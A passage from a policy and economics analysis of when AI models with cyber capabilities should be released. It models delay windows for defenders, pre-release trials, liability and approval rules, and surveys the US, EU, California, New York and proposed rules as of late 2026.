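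If the safeguards deter only 10% of casual misuse and everything else stays at the baseline, controlled access becomes the best of the four policies.

Faster substitution does not reverse this. If attackers' average search time falls to 5.5 months, immediate release with safeguards is best when the safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse, but controlled access and a two-year window both do better when they deter 10%.

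### When a rule binds only some developers

A country that makes its own developers wait blocks only some of the ways attackers can get a substitute. In the earlier example, attackers waited an average of 11.6 months to get one through theft, distillation or a rival's publication. Stopping publication everywhere would raise the average to 22.5 months, but if half of the publication risk came from abroad, a national ban would raise it only to 15.3 months.

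In 2026 most of the leading closed models were American, while the open-weight models closest behind them were Chinese. A US rule could delay the most advanced capabilities, but judging by measured lags, a comparable open-weight model would arrive after about five months. US controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained. Chinese rules for public AI services give China no power to recall copies abroad.

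The value of delay also depends on whether the substitute is secret or public. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, restricting the original still keeps the capability from ordinary criminals. Once a rival publishes comparable weights, ordinary criminals can get the capability too, and most of the harm from irreversible release has already happened. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives opportunistic attackers almost no chance of finding a substitute, which is reasonable when the substitute is stolen but not when its weights are public. After a comparable public release, the case for continued restriction is weaker than the paper's model implies.

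A timing rule could deal with this by ending the wait early when a comparable model that the rule doesn't cover becomes public. The paper similarly recommends reviewing a restriction when new foreign weights appear or the cost of running them falls sharply. But a regulator would have to define "comparable" in advance, because a developer eager to release would choose the most favourable test. In July 2026, such a developer could have cited Kimi K3's one success in ten on the simulated network and ignored its failure on all 41 browser flaws.

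Ending the delay early also lets the least cautious developer set the release date for everyone else. OpenAI's provision for relaxing its safeguards after a rival's release has the same weakness. A country could reduce the problem by persuading the few foreign developers near the frontier to wait as well. Some already take precautions without being required to. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights.

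Delaying release by a few months can be useful even if rivals and open-weight models later catch up, and each new model brings another few months. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached attackers. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on better security. That is probably right about any one level of capability over several years.

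Restricting a model may also slow the arrival of substitutes. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If distillation is an important route for rivals, limiting a model to a few partners makes it harder to copy, because rivals can't collect its outputs as easily as they could after a public release. The paper treats λS as fixed, so it leaves out this benefit. A five-month lag behind models that anyone could query may therefore understate the lag behind a model that only selected defenders can use.

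## When is review before release needed?

In a pre-release review, someone outside the company tries to find out how dangerous the model is and then decides whether the public should have it. A fixed delay, by contrast, can help defenders even if nobody learns anything about the model in the meantime. Review matters most when a developer sincerely underestimates the danger, because the threat of damages does little to deter a company that doesn't expect to cause harm.

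### A fully liable developer that skips the trial

Suppose release brings society a benefit of 100, but there is a 30% chance that the model also causes harm of 300. Immediate and permanent release is then worth 10 on average. A small trial would reveal whether the model is harmful. It costs almost nothing to run but uses up a tenth of the model's useful life. Releasing the model only if the trial shows it is safe is worth 63 on average, because society has a 70% chance of getting 90.

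Now suppose the developer earns 30 from release, has to pay for all of the harm, and puts the chance of harm at 1%. It expects 27 from immediate release and 26.7 from the trial, so it skips the trial. It does so because it disagrees about the risk, not because it is hiding information or avoiding liability.

The choice is close, and a developer would run the trial if it put the chance at 1.1% or more. With less liability, it would skip the trial more readily. If it paid for 30% of the harm, which is the right share when everyone agrees about the danger, it would skip the trial at any estimate below 4.8%. If it paid for 10%, it would skip the trial whatever its estimate.

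### Why charges fail under disagreement

Guerreiro and colleagues study a fuller version of this problem in the May 2026 draft of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their model has two periods. In the first, the developer can sell its AI system to everyone or to a limited number of users, and a larger group is more likely to produce public evidence about the harm. In the second, the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the system. The developer charges users everything the system is worth to them, so it collects the whole benefit but suffers only a small part of the harm. It also expects less harm than the regulator does, and neither persuades the other.

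If the developer and regulator agreed about the risk, making the developer pay for actual harm would lead to the right decisions. But an optimistic developer underestimates how much it will have to pay, as in the example above. The regulator could instead charge the developer at release for the harm the regulator expects. In the example, a charge of 90 on immediate release would make the developer choose the trial.

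That solution works only because the trial in the example has a fixed size. Suppose instead that the size can vary, the chance of harm is 50%, both periods count equally, and the developer collects the whole benefit of 100. A trial with 25% of users has a 50% chance of revealing whether the system is safe, and a trial with 81% has a 90% chance. The best trial for society includes 25% of users. It does 12.5 more harm than good on average while it runs, but the chance of learning that the system is safe is worth 25.

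The regulator now charges 150, the harm it expects, for a full first-period release, and a proportionate amount for a smaller one. After a successful trial, it charges for the harm the trial revealed. An optimistic developer expects good news from the trial, so it is willing to pay for a large one.

| Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | Trial it runs at a charge of 150 | Charge that leads to the right trial | Trial it runs at a charge of 170 |
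|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% of users | 190 | 41% of users |
| 30% | 49% of users | 170 | 25% of users |
| 50% | 25% of users | 150 | 13% of users |

To get the right trial from every developer, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more. But it cannot observe what a developer believes, and if it asked, every developer would claim to be worried to pay the lower charge of 150. A single charge of 170 makes some trials too large and others too small.

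Under the two-stage rule that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, the regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk and doesn't have to know what the developer believes. It first decides between full release and a trial, and for a trial it sets the maximum number of users. After seeing the trial results, it approves wider release or orders withdrawal. In the example, it would cap the trial at 25% of users. Without any charge, each of these developers would want to sell to more people than that, so under the cap each sells to exactly 25%.

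The rule also works for developers that cannot pay. If the developer in the first example could pay no more than the 30 it earned, it would expect more from immediate release (21) than from the trial (18.9), even if it shared the regulator's estimate of 30%. A cap on users doesn't depend on the developer's assets.

### What approval alone leaves out

In the January 2024 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded instead that a regulator's approval was not enough, because the developer also chose how novel to make its system, and the harm from more novel systems was more uncertain. A developer that needed approval but paid no damages would build something too risky, because it would earn the revenue if the regulator approved the system, while other people would bear most of the remaining harm.

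In that version everyone agreed about the risks, so full liability led the developer to choose the right system and make the right decisions about trial and release. If damages could not exceed the developer's revenue, combining liability with a compulsory trial came close to the best outcome. Its only flaw was requiring trials for systems that should have been released immediately, which does little harm if a trial takes up a small part of a system's life.

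By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had added disagreement about risk and made the two-stage rule their main result. They had also dropped the developer's choice of how novel a system to build, so the later drafts start with a finished system. Real developers make that choice and also disagree with regulators about risk. Approval can correct for a developer's optimism about a model it has already trained, but it gives the developer less reason to avoid training a needlessly dangerous one. Liability can provide that reason, which is an argument for using both. Henry and colleagues also combine approval and liability, mainly to influence how long a firm keeps testing.

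### Can a trial reveal misuse?

Guerreiro and colleagues use a formula in which the chance of learning about harm depends on how many people are in the trial. For a cyber-capable model, who those people are matters more, since even a large trial among vetted defenders reveals little about misuse. Experts hired to attack test systems can fill only part of that gap, because they cannot show how many criminals would try to misuse the model.

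A trial can be worth running even if it often misses the danger. Suppose the trial in the first example detects only half of the harmful models and never raises a false alarm. Running it is then worth 36 instead of 63, still far more than the 10 from immediate release. A longer trial has to detect more of the harmful models. If it used up half of the model's useful life, it would have to detect more than one in six to be better than immediate release.

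Some developers argue that only wide use can reveal a model's dangers, and this may be true of misuse. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman telling an interviewer that the way to address the risks is to "ship product and learn". But this argument supports expanding hosted access gradually at least as well as it supports a sudden public release. After the first trial, a regulator could admit some less thoroughly vetted users and monitor them closely for attempts at abuse before opening the service to everyone.

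Even trials that include the right people miss some harms. Drug companies test new medicines on patients with the relevant disease, yet *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of the new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons. The article also cites an American study that put the share at 2.9%, or 16 of 548 drugs. Passing a review is therefore a poor reason to stop monitoring a model.

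### What if the developer is right?

Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's beliefs are more accurate, the two-stage rule forces it to run unnecessary trials. There is no obvious way to tell in advance who is right. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

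A regulator that is unsure of the risk may still do better to require a trial, because wrongly skipping one can lose more than wrongly requiring one. If the developer in the first example is right that the chance of harm is 1%, immediate release is worth 97 to society and the trial 89.1, so requiring the trial loses 7.9. If the regulator is right, skipping the trial loses 53. The regulator should therefore require the trial unless it is at least 87% sure that the developer is right. This threshold would be lower if the trial took longer or the possible harm were smaller.

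The developer may be better informed than the regulator, not just more optimistic. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, neither side has private evidence and both learn from the trial. A developer with private test results could share good ones to avoid a trial but has little reason to volunteer bad ones. Reviewers therefore need access to the AI model itself as well as the developer's summary of its tests.

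### Trial or release that can be undone?

The first example treats release as permanent. In Guerreiro and colleagues' main model, the developer can withdraw the system in the second period, and all harm then stops. This option makes early release more attractive. If the first example allowed withdrawal, releasing the system to everyone and withdrawing it after a tenth of its life if it proved harmful would be worth 64, compared with 63 for a trial. The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model requires a trial only if the expected harm is greater than the benefit.

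Immediate release loses its advantage if even a small share of the later harm continues after withdrawal. If 2% continued because attackers kept the exploits they had written, immediate release would be worth about 62.4, and the trial would be better.

Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversible release by removing the second period. The regulator then approves any system whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. In the first example, it would approve immediate release and gain 10. But removing that period also rules out a reversible trial, such as hosting the model before releasing its weights.

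*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies what a regulator should do when it can learn about an activity's effects only by letting it go ahead. Its main example is a company merger. US and European authorities approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and six years later the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook for anticompetitive behaviour. By then the merger's effects were easier to judge, but undoing it would have been expensive.

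In their model, the regulator should block an activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good and undoing the activity would cost too much. Suppose the chance of harm in the first example is 40%, so release loses 20 on average. If the only choices are to release the model or block it, release is still worthwhile if withdrawal would cost less than 130, because there is a 60% chance of finding out that the model is safe. If withdrawal would cost more, the regulator should block it.

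### When should the regulator promise not to reopen a decision?

The threat of reversal can stop a firm from releasing a useful model, even though a regulator normally benefits from being able to change its mind. Suppose a model is worth 100 to society if it is safe, does net damage of 200 if it is harmful, and has a 10% chance of being harmful. The developer earns only 5 if the model stays available, because most of the benefit goes to users of free software. If the regulator ordered withdrawal, the developer would lose 60 in refunds and rebuilding work. With a 10% chance of that order, it expects to lose 1.5, so it doesn't release the model.

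| Regulator's policy | Does the developer release? | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| May order withdrawal | No | 0 |
| Promises not to reopen the decision | Yes | 70 |
| May order withdrawal but compensates the developer | Yes | 84 |

These figures assume that the regulator could withdraw a harmful model before it did damage. A payment of 15 on withdrawal would be enough to persuade the developer to go ahead. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that if the regulator cannot pay compensation, promising not to reopen the decision can be better than keeping the power to do so.

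The promise makes sense only if most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer and the worst case is tolerable. If the harmful version of the model did net damage of 2,000, the promise would be worth −110 to society. A regulator could instead promise to withdraw the model only for serious harm, but Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that such a promise is hard to enforce. Outsiders can see whether a regulator has reopened a case more easily than they can see what standard it applied.

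The possibility of a later review can also improve a firm's behaviour. A developer that wants to keep its approval has a reason to suspend abusive accounts quickly, even if it loses revenue. In the theory, this works when the firm gains more from continuing an activity that is good for society than from continuing a harmful one. Otherwise, a regulator can learn little from good behaviour about whether the activity is harmful.

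But the firm may also make reversal harder, so that the regulator is less likely to order it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's integration of WhatsApp with its other services had this effect. An AI developer could encourage hospitals to build essential systems on its model before the second review. Publishing the weights would make reversal impossible, so approval of a hosted service shouldn't automatically cover releasing the weights.

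### Limits that rise with the regulator's confidence

Two stages may be too few for a model that is released gradually, first to a handful of partners and eventually to the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a developer that continually decides how far to take a technology while learning privately about its dangers. Development is irreversible, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that works best under the worst pattern of learning.

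Under that policy, the developer pays a fixed entry fee and nothing more to continue, but must stop at a hard limit, whatever it has learned. Below the limit, it can continue or stop in response to what it learns. The developer is assumed to want more development than the regulator does, so if bad news makes the developer stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", where a developer is just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Suppose each expansion of access brings society a benefit of 100 but causes 300 in harm if the model is dangerous. The developer earns 30 and pays for 20% of the harm, so it wants to expand as long as the chance of danger is below 50%. Society should stop at 33%. If the absence of disasters keeps the developer's estimate at 45%, it keeps expanding,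 and society loses an average of 35 each time. This can easily happen when disasters are rare, because long periods without one are normal even if the model is dangerous.

If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the limit as its own confidence changes, rather than raise it because the developer reports being confident. For a dual-use model, the regulator might give 50 organisations access at first, and 500 once its own testers have confirmed that the safeguards hold and that partners have installed patches.

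This result doesn't show that limits are better than liability. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the charges depend on how far development has gone, and the regulator cannot make the developer pay more after harm occurs. Limiting the number of users is also a crude way to limit danger when one attacker can do more damage than a million ordinary customers. A regulator that cannot run its own tests also has no good basis for changing the limit.

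### What drug-review deadlines did

A regulator that has to learn before it decides can always ask for more time. The FDA drew complaints about such delays in the 1980s and early 1990s, and from 1992 it accepted deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. It promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

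In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the effect of FDA deadlines on drug safety. They counted how many approved drugs later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind. Their first results were 14% for drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% for drugs approved at other times.

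The FDA found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005.

| Time of approval | Drugs | Later had a severe safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline | 88 | 15% |
| Any other time | 226 | 5% |

Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records also missed many. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few corrections can change the ratio considerably. The gap is still too large to explain by chance alone.

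It is less clear that the deadlines caused the problems. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the last moment, and those drugs would then have had more problems than the others even without a deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions cluster just before deadlines, which fits either explanation. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also responded to the 2008 study.

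The study also compares drugs with others that went through the same system of deadlines. It leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug a year earlier, so it cannot show whether patients were worse off than under the slower system.

### A fixed wait, a deadline or an open-ended review

The choice between these rules depends partly on how many models are dangerous. Suppose half of the submitted models are like the one in the two-date calculation, for which the best wait is 4.6 months, and the other half do no harm. Reviewers can tell the two apart, and defenders can prepare during the review. For the table, suppose also that an open-ended review takes five months to clear a harmless model and holds a dangerous one for 9.2 months, the wait a regulator prefers if it counts harm twice.

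| Rule | Value of a harmless model | Value of a dangerous model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Fixed wait of 4.6 months | 63 | 37.8 | 50.4 |
| Review with a one-month deadline | 90.5 | 37.8 | 64.1 |
| Review with a three-month deadline | 74.1 | 37.8 | 55.9 |
| Open-ended review | 60.7 | 31.7 | 46.2 |

In this example, a fixed wait for every model is worse than no rule because it delays too many harmless models. It is better than immediate release if more than about two-thirds of the models it covers are dangerous. If nearly all are dangerous, it does almost as well as a perfect review and needs no reviewers. A fixed wait therefore suits a narrow class of models that a quick test has already identified as highly capable.

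Review is more useful when models differ and a test can tell them apart, but it has to be quick. In the example, a review that takes more than about two months is worse than no review. An open-ended review could also last longer than the roughly five months that open-weight developers have recently needed to catch up.

A shorter deadline probably leads to more mistakes. Suppose, using the drug percentages only for illustration, that a one-month review mistakes 15% of dangerous models for harmless ones and a three-month review mistakes 5%. The quicker review is still better, at 63.4 against 55.9, because the dangerous models in this example do limited damage. The slower review becomes better if each mistake harms society by more than about 164, roughly twice the harm of releasing the dangerous model on the first day. A regulator could reasonably take longer over open weights than over a hosted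 service.

The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when it passes. If the developer may then release the model to everyone, a regulator that is still unsure has to either approve it or quickly find a reason to refuse. If the developer still may not release it, the regulator can extend the review by doing nothing. A better default would let existing users keep access without adding new ones, and require the regulator to publish its unanswered questions and set a new date.

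## What do laws and agreements now require before release?

As of early December 2026, neither US nor EU law sets a minimum wait before a developer can release a dual-use model. US federal policy offers a voluntary sequence for granting access. The EU and California require documents around the time of release. Only the European Commission has a specific power to keep an AI model off the market.

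### The US order puts the government first

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities, which it calls "covered frontier models".

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development belongs in that category. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

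The 30 days in the order come before the model's release to partners, which is followed by public release. Press accounts, including The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* and a report by PPC Land (2026), instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order does not set how long partners should have the model before the public does, so a developer could follow it and still give defenders only a day's head start.

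The 30 days are also a maximum. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. In the two-date calculation, the best achievable value falls from 37.8 to about 34 if only the government has the model for a month and nobody patches during that time.

The loss is smaller if the government shares the flaws it finds. The order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. It also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

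But no provision requires an agency to give the clearinghouse what it finds during its 30 days. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models are covered, also gathers foreign intelligence, so it may want to keep some flaws secret.

### Can a developer refuse the review?

The order contains no penalty for refusing. It states that nothing in its section on releases authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model, so officials cannot use it to block a release. The only punishment it mentions is for people who use AI to break into computers, whom the attorney general must prioritise for prosecution.

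A company may still feel pressure to take part, especially if it sells to federal agencies or needs their goodwill on another matter. A few days before the government finished the framework, Hess (2026) listed whether it was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

### A framework that few people have read

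The agencies met their 1 August deadline for writing the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a narrow scope: the tests cover the hacking capabilities of advanced US models. The order likewise defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the tests.

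CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the records, and the government released 132 pages that month. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the result "very partly" revealing. By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The order's 30-day limit is public, but how long reviews actually take and the threshold for a covered model are not.

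More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed it with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argues that this entrenches the biggest laboratories.

The complaint is reasonable even though the review is voluntary. A company that knows the threshold and the procedure can schedule the government's review alongside its own tests and lose no time. A newcomer might not learn that its model is covered until the end. In the two-date calculation, an unplanned one-month delay reduces the value of the release by almost 10%.

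Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers could train their models to pass published ones, and attackers could learn what the government can detect. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. The government could publish the timetable, how it chooses partners and the treatment of open weights without revealing any test questions.

A second agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no provision on release dates. Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and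 said AI companies should police themselves.

### The EU: a report by release day and a power to withdraw

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before release. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, keep technical documents for regulators and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model.

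The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets more detailed deadlines. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If the report is not ready and the company is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and finish the full one up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may not get the full report until three weeks after the model's public release.

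Under the code, a signatory can release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must always assess the risk of cyberattacks. The code gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. A developer might start with vetted users and hold back the weights, then expand access as evidence comes in. Staged access would allow a defender-first window, but the code does not require one.

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission got its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. PPC Land reports that in June, before it had those powers, the Commission obtained access to Claude Mythos through an agreement with Anthropic. It can now demand documents and access to a model to run its own evaluation. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can fine a developer that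 does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The largest fine, 3% of annual revenue, equals about 11 days of sales. If one model brought in half of a company's revenue, releasing it a month early would bring in about 4% of annual revenue, more than the fine. For a hosted service, the power to withdraw the model is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine, though that power is much weaker for open weights.

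The Act also applies only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. A developer could release a model elsewhere first, and attackers could still use it against European hospitals.

### California: the developer writes its own conditions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts extra duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

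A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Large developers' reports include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

The statute defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Letting a bank use a new model to search the bank's own software probably counts as deployment. If so, the report is due at the start of a defender-first window, not when the public gets access.

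California may learn about some risks before a model's release, because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers also have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. But the office cannot use either report to stop a release.

According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must also write, publish and follow its own safety framework. This makes voluntary commitments partly enforceable. If a company promised in its framework to give defenders three months of early access but gave them only one month, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in this group. The company could also change its framework if it published the new version and its reasons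 within 30 days.

The law is poorly suited to ordinary cybercrime. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on one hospital would usually be too small to meet the threshold, and a large attack might not count if a criminal directed the model at each step.

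*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's main purpose as generating evidence for later policy. Regulating too early may entrench bad methods, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. Companies therefore design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The paper adds that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, so for now it has limited ability to check those claims.

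### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law drops that ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as bringing the law into line with California's, after Governor Hochul objected that the original imposed broad duties without enough detail. The amendments also give the state's financial regulator wide authority to write and enforce rules. Morrison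 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so none of them has a waiting period as its main requirement.

### Has federal law replaced the state rules?

Congress has considered replacing the state rules but has not done so. A House draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

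Senate negotiators have discussed a broader bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

The bill would be the first US rule to give an official clear power over release. But the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said the talks were about biological or nuclear threats, so the power might not cover a model whose main danger was hacking.

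Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in a joint letter for binding standards set by the government, independent testing before deployment, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. On 3 December, Parekh (2026) was still asking in *AI* who would write the federal rules in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

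In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different kind of timing rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and a wider effort to pace the most advanced development.

Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already follows a version with a 14-day wait.

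This wait applies to development, so the company could sell the model to the public during those 60 to 90 days. It might even release the model sooner, because it could serve customers with the computing power and staff it would otherwise have used for research.

The speed limit could still affect the best release date, because models would take longer to become obsolete. Suppose this lowers the discount rate in the two-date calculation by a third. Waiting then sacrifices less of a model's value, and society's preferred delay rises from 4.6 months to about 6.4. A developer that paid for 30% of the harm would also wait that long, but one that paid for 10% would still release at once. The speed limit therefore gives defenders more time between models, but doesn't ensure that they get any of them first.

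### Is the plan regulatory capture?

*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported in September that major developers supported Amodei's earlier call for a slower pace, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. His November plan was less well received. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic and notes that Amodei wants the government to impose his proposals on every leading AI company. A chief executive who proposes rules for the whole industry invites accusations of regulatory capture.

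Amodei points to steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, including letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and writes that it has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. These steps are some evidence that he is sincere, but they do not refute the charge of self-interest, because a rule adds little burden for a company that already follows it and may burden its competitors heavily.

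The charge is stronger against the audits and resident evaluators than against the speed limit. Audits and evaluators have fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one. The speed limit would most restrict the company with the strongest model, because that company gains most from using its model in research. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so the limit would restrict it as well as its closest rivals.

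Support from those rivals is also ambiguous. In Qi's preemption game, firms can all be better off if something forces them to wait, so they might support a rule for honest reasons. But companies that wanted less competition would support it too. One test would be whether they still supported the plan if independent officials set the thresholds and small developers were exempt from the costly parts.

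Another objection is that foreign developers would carry on while American ones waited. Amodei also opposes a general pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would keep export restrictions while seeking coordination with China. He welcomes a White House plan for an incident hotline between the two countries, but that would not commit either country to a release date.

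### Warning defenders before there is a release date

Defenders could also start preparing before the developer has decided when to release the model. O'Brien and colleagues propose a government coordinator that would take reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and independent researchers, and pass the important ones to groups of agencies responsible for defence in each field. Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture.

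The clearinghouse in the 2026 order does part of this job, but it deals with individual software flaws. A report on a capability can be useful before anyone has found a particular flaw. If a developer reported that its unreleased model could turn patches into exploits within an hour, hospitals and software companies would know to install patches faster.

Suppose defenders in the two-date calculation get such a warning two months before the model is ready and begin preparing at the usual rate. Expected harm when the model is ready then falls from 80 to about 59, and the best further delay falls from 4.6 months to 2.6. The value of release to society rises from 37.8 to about 46. The gain would be smaller if defenders needed the model itself to find most of the flaws, but they could still clear their backlog of existing patches.

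O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to assign the coordinator, clarify the law on reporting and fund government testing. They also recommend a common vocabulary, so agencies can tell an urgent report from a routine one. Developers would need procedures for receiving reports from outside researchers and plans for responding to them.

A warning could leak and show attackers what to try, which is a reason to send technical details only to the defenders who need them. Developers might also avoid looking for capabilities they would have to report, as the firm in Figueroa and colleagues' model avoids looking for harm. Mandatory reporting alone would not solve this, because a company cannot report capabilities it has not tested for. It would also need a duty to test, or protection for companies from having their own reports become the main evidence against them.

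The proposal has no fixed delay and gives nobody the power to stop a release. Its advantage is that preparation can begin during development, when the company loses no sales.

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it sets before release | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and framework | In place, voluntary, framework secret | Order of access: government for up to 30 days, then partners | Nobody |
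| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nothing about timing; internal controls and audits | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission's powers since 2 August 2026 | Notice of a model with systemic risk; technical documents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU code of practice | In place for companies that sign | Risk report by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | The developer, if it judges the risks unacceptable |
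| California's SB 53 | In force | Public report before or at release; large developers also publish a safety framework | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosures and risk-management documents | No ban on release in the amended law |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, no published text | Duty to design against catastrophic risk | The federal government, subject to court challenge |
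| Amodei's plan | Proposal; Anthropic follows a 14-day version of the speed limit | Risk assessments and tests; the 60–90 days apply to AI research, not release | Not settled by the speed limit |
| Coordinated disclosure | Proposal | Early warning to defenders, with no release date | Nobody |

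## Who set the release dates of 2026, and what followed?

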